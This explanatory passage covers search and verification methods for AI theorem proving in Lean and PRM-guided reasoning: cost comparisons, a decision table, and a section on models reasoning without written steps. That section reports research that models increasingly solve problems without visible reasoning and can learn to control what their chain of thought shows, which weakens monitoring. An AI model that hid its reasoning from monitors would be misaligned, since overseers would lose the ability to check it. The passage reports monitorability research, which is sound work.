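Tree search over single tactics was the first way to automate proving in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Many newer systems search over larger units. In AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 successor to AlphaProof, language-model agents edit a proof sketch and call AlphaProof to fill in parts of it. Other agents rate the sketches to decide which to develop. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The ratings are learned judgements and may be wrong, but Lean checks the final proof.

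Some of the newer searches are also cheap. *VERITAS* (2026) first tries to prove each of 244 theorems with one call to a language model, then searches only for proofs of those still unproved. The search costs two to three cents per additional proof, compared with seven to eight for two earlier styles of prover. With either of two small commercial models, a complete run costs less than one cent per theorem. Much of the saving comes from asking the model for suggestions once per expansion instead of once per tactic.

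*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes problems on which guided search reduced the cost of a proof from $9.37 to $2.85 and from $10.82 to $3.24. On another problem, a memory of failed attempts reduced the cost from $17.26 to $4.56. These are individual examples, so they don't show the average saving.

Deciding when to stop retrying a proof also saves money. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that uses failed attempts to estimate the chance and cost of succeeding on the next one, then either tries again or divides the problem into different parts. On some of the university-level problems in PutnamBench, this cut costs by 28.2% on average without reducing performance.

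However, cost per proof can make a system look cheap by excluding its most expensive failures. *h1* (2026) compares its prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems and measures the cost of successful attempts. On one problem, every h1 attempt ran into the time limits of Lean, the proof checker, so the cost comparison leaves that problem out.

### Reasoning without written steps

A PRM can score only the steps that the policy writes out. If a policy answers Tom's problem with the single line "Tom pays 144 dollars", the step reward for that line is an outcome reward, and the search has no earlier step to branch from.

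This is becoming a practical concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reasoned better without written steps if their base model was better at predicting text, and that some changes in network design also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collects evidence for the link with text prediction. If that link holds, ordinary progress in training will keep reducing how much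 a policy needs to write.

Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A step reward is based on that text, so it could improve the written steps without improving the reasoning behind the answer.

Both organisations studied whether people can monitor AI systems, not whether PRMs still work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. On hard problems, policies still write long solutions that a PRM can score. Answer checks and votes do not depend on written steps. Formal proofs are less at risk than prose, because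 Lean needs a complete proof no matter how the policy found it.

### Which method suits which problem

Four questions decide most cases. The boundaries in the table are judgement calls, and a team should test them on its own problems.

| Question | Answer | When answering questions | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the final answer? | Yes | Sample until an answer passes, then use tree search on the problems that remain | Reward correct answers |
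| | No, but it can compare answers | Take a majority vote | Use problems with known answers, and check as many as possible |
| | Neither | Have a generative verifier choose among a few solutions, and have people read samples | Keep runs with a learned reward short, and watch for hacking |
| Does the scorer know this kind of problem? | Yes, tests confirm it | Use a narrow beam search, or weight the vote by PRM scores | Add step rewards to the answer checks |
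| | No, or nobody has tested it | Leave the scorer out | Leave the scorer out |
| How often does the policy succeed unaided? | Usually | Write one solution, or take a small vote | Move on to harder problems |
| | Sometimes | Take more samples | Reward correct answers |
| | Almost never | Use tree search if a program can check the result, otherwise a stronger policy | Distil from a stronger model, or use tree search to find solutions |
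| How large is the budget? | Small | Write one solution, or use a narrow beam search with a tested PRM | Distil from a stronger model |
| | Large, but the answer is urgent | Sample in parallel | |
| | Large, with time to wait | Compare MCTS with a vote that uses the same compute | Compare tree search with longer ordinary training |

The answers can favor different methods, and whether a final check is possible should usually count most. Suppose a team's policy proves a typical Lean theorem in 2% of attempts. With 64 independent attempts, it would prove such a theorem 73% of the time, and Lean would identify the valid proof. The team can therefore start with those attempts, even though the low success rate seems to call for tree search, and use the search only on the theorems that remain, as VERITAS does after a single attempt.

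If the same policy solves 2% of ordinary word problems and nobody has the answers, 64 attempts will contain one or two correct solutions on average. A majority vote will rarely select them, and a PRM would have to rank one of them above more than 60 wrong ones. Unless the PRM has done this on similar problems, the team would do better to spend its budget on a stronger policy.
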